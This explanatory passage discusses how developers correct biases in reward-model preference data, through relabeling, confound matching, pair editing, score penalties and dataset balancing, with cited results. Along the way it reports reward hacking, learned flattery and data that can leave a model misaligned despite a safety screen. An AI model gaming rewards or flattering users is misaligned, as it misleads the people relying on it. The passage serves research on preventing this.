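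The developer keeps the language corrections and drops the pairs about seeing a doctor. For the vague risks, the developer sides with the patients and doctors, checks that the old figures are still right, and reverses the labels. A new policy then gives a number 72 per cent of the time. But the developer finds that some of its replies to people with a dying parent open with survival rates. Some of those people would want the figure at once, and others would not want it at all. The correction has replaced the lawyers' preference with another that also doesn't suit everybody.

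### Correcting what an audit finds

When an audit finds that particular pairs teach the wrong thing, the most direct correction is to relabel them. Movva and colleagues took LMArena pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied, and swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25. Training on the swapped labels raised the score to 46.2 per cent, with no clear loss on the other parts.

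Swapping the labels also overrules the voters. Few people would object when the request is for help with violence. But the team also classed the voters' preference for sexual role-play as potentially unsafe. That preference made responses that avoided such role-play 14 points less likely to win. An adult who wants such a story could know everything the researchers know and still disagree. Swapping labels affects model rankings as well as training. When the team recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

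If the fault is a confound such as length or authorship, the developer can match the two sides of each pair on it. Keeping only pairs of similar length removes most of the direct signal for length, and using the same author for both texts stops a reward model from learning to recognise people or machines. But matching discards many pairs, and it treats length as irrelevant, which is a loss to anyone who thinks an answer should win partly for being thorough. The developer could instead keep pairs of unequal length and reweight them so that the longer text wins half the time for each kind of question.

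Editing a single fact or feature gives tighter control. In Li and colleagues' damaged captions, the chosen and rejected texts are almost identical apart from the error. He and colleagues correct a trained reward model with edits. They add a suspected bias to the response people rejected, then train on the edited pair so that the model learns that the bias shouldn't help a worse answer.

They also trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, which shows how much the edits themselves contributed. The figures are percentages on two tests of resistance to such biases.

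| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

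The edited pairs did best every time, but more than half of their gain on RewardHackBench came from extra training of any kind. The list of biases is also open to dispute. It includes decisive wording, which many people would agree to discount, and precise ranges of uncertainty, which the team included because they can make an answer look better calibrated than it is. A scientist might reply that an answer without such ranges is worse, and would not want a reward model to learn to ignore them.

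Developers can also leave the pairs alone and correct the score. Bhalla and colleagues subtract a penalty for the unwanted feature:

corrected score = score − λ × strength of the feature

In the earlier worked example, if confident answers received a penalty of 1.25, the choice between the answers would depend on correctness. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the reward model itself, using 53,678 preference pairs to find a direction of change for each attribute and another 13,172 to choose the size of the change. The developer still has to decide which attributes to correct and, by choosing the evaluation data, how much change is enough.

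Such corrections work only if the unwanted feature can be separated from the others. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, most methods also reduced tables, emojis and dashes. Penalising the score worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests. But the team couldn't reliably reduce flattery about physics, perhaps because the model was already flattering on other subjects and the pairs contained little to separate the two kinds of flattery.

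Deleting the offending pairs isn't always enough. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of objectionable fan fiction, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more such examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, and suspect that the remaining pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

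To limit drift over several rounds of training, Kim and colleagues keep the mix of preferred features fixed. They use a classifier to assign features to each new prompt, adjust the assignments so that the overall proportions match those in the original human data, and instruct the model to write responses with the assigned features. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate by 7.7 points over the starting model, about 2 points more than a standard method with an outside reward model. The method also preserves any bias in the original proportions, so it suits a developer who has already audited them.

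A developer who can't remove a bias may be able to balance it with a rule that has the opposite bias. If the longer text wins 65 per cent of the pairs from one archive and 35 per cent of an equal number from another, it wins half of the combined pairs. But length has to balance within each kind of question, so the two biases don't cancel if one archive is about programming and the other about cooking.

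The two rules also need to differ on the feature in question. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's voters share Reddit users' taste for flippant jokes, while HH-RLHF's annotators don't. Adding LMArena's pairs to Reddit's would leave that taste in place, but adding HH-RLHF's would weaken it. The proportions determine how much it weakens, so the developer who sets them is deciding how funny the assistant should be.
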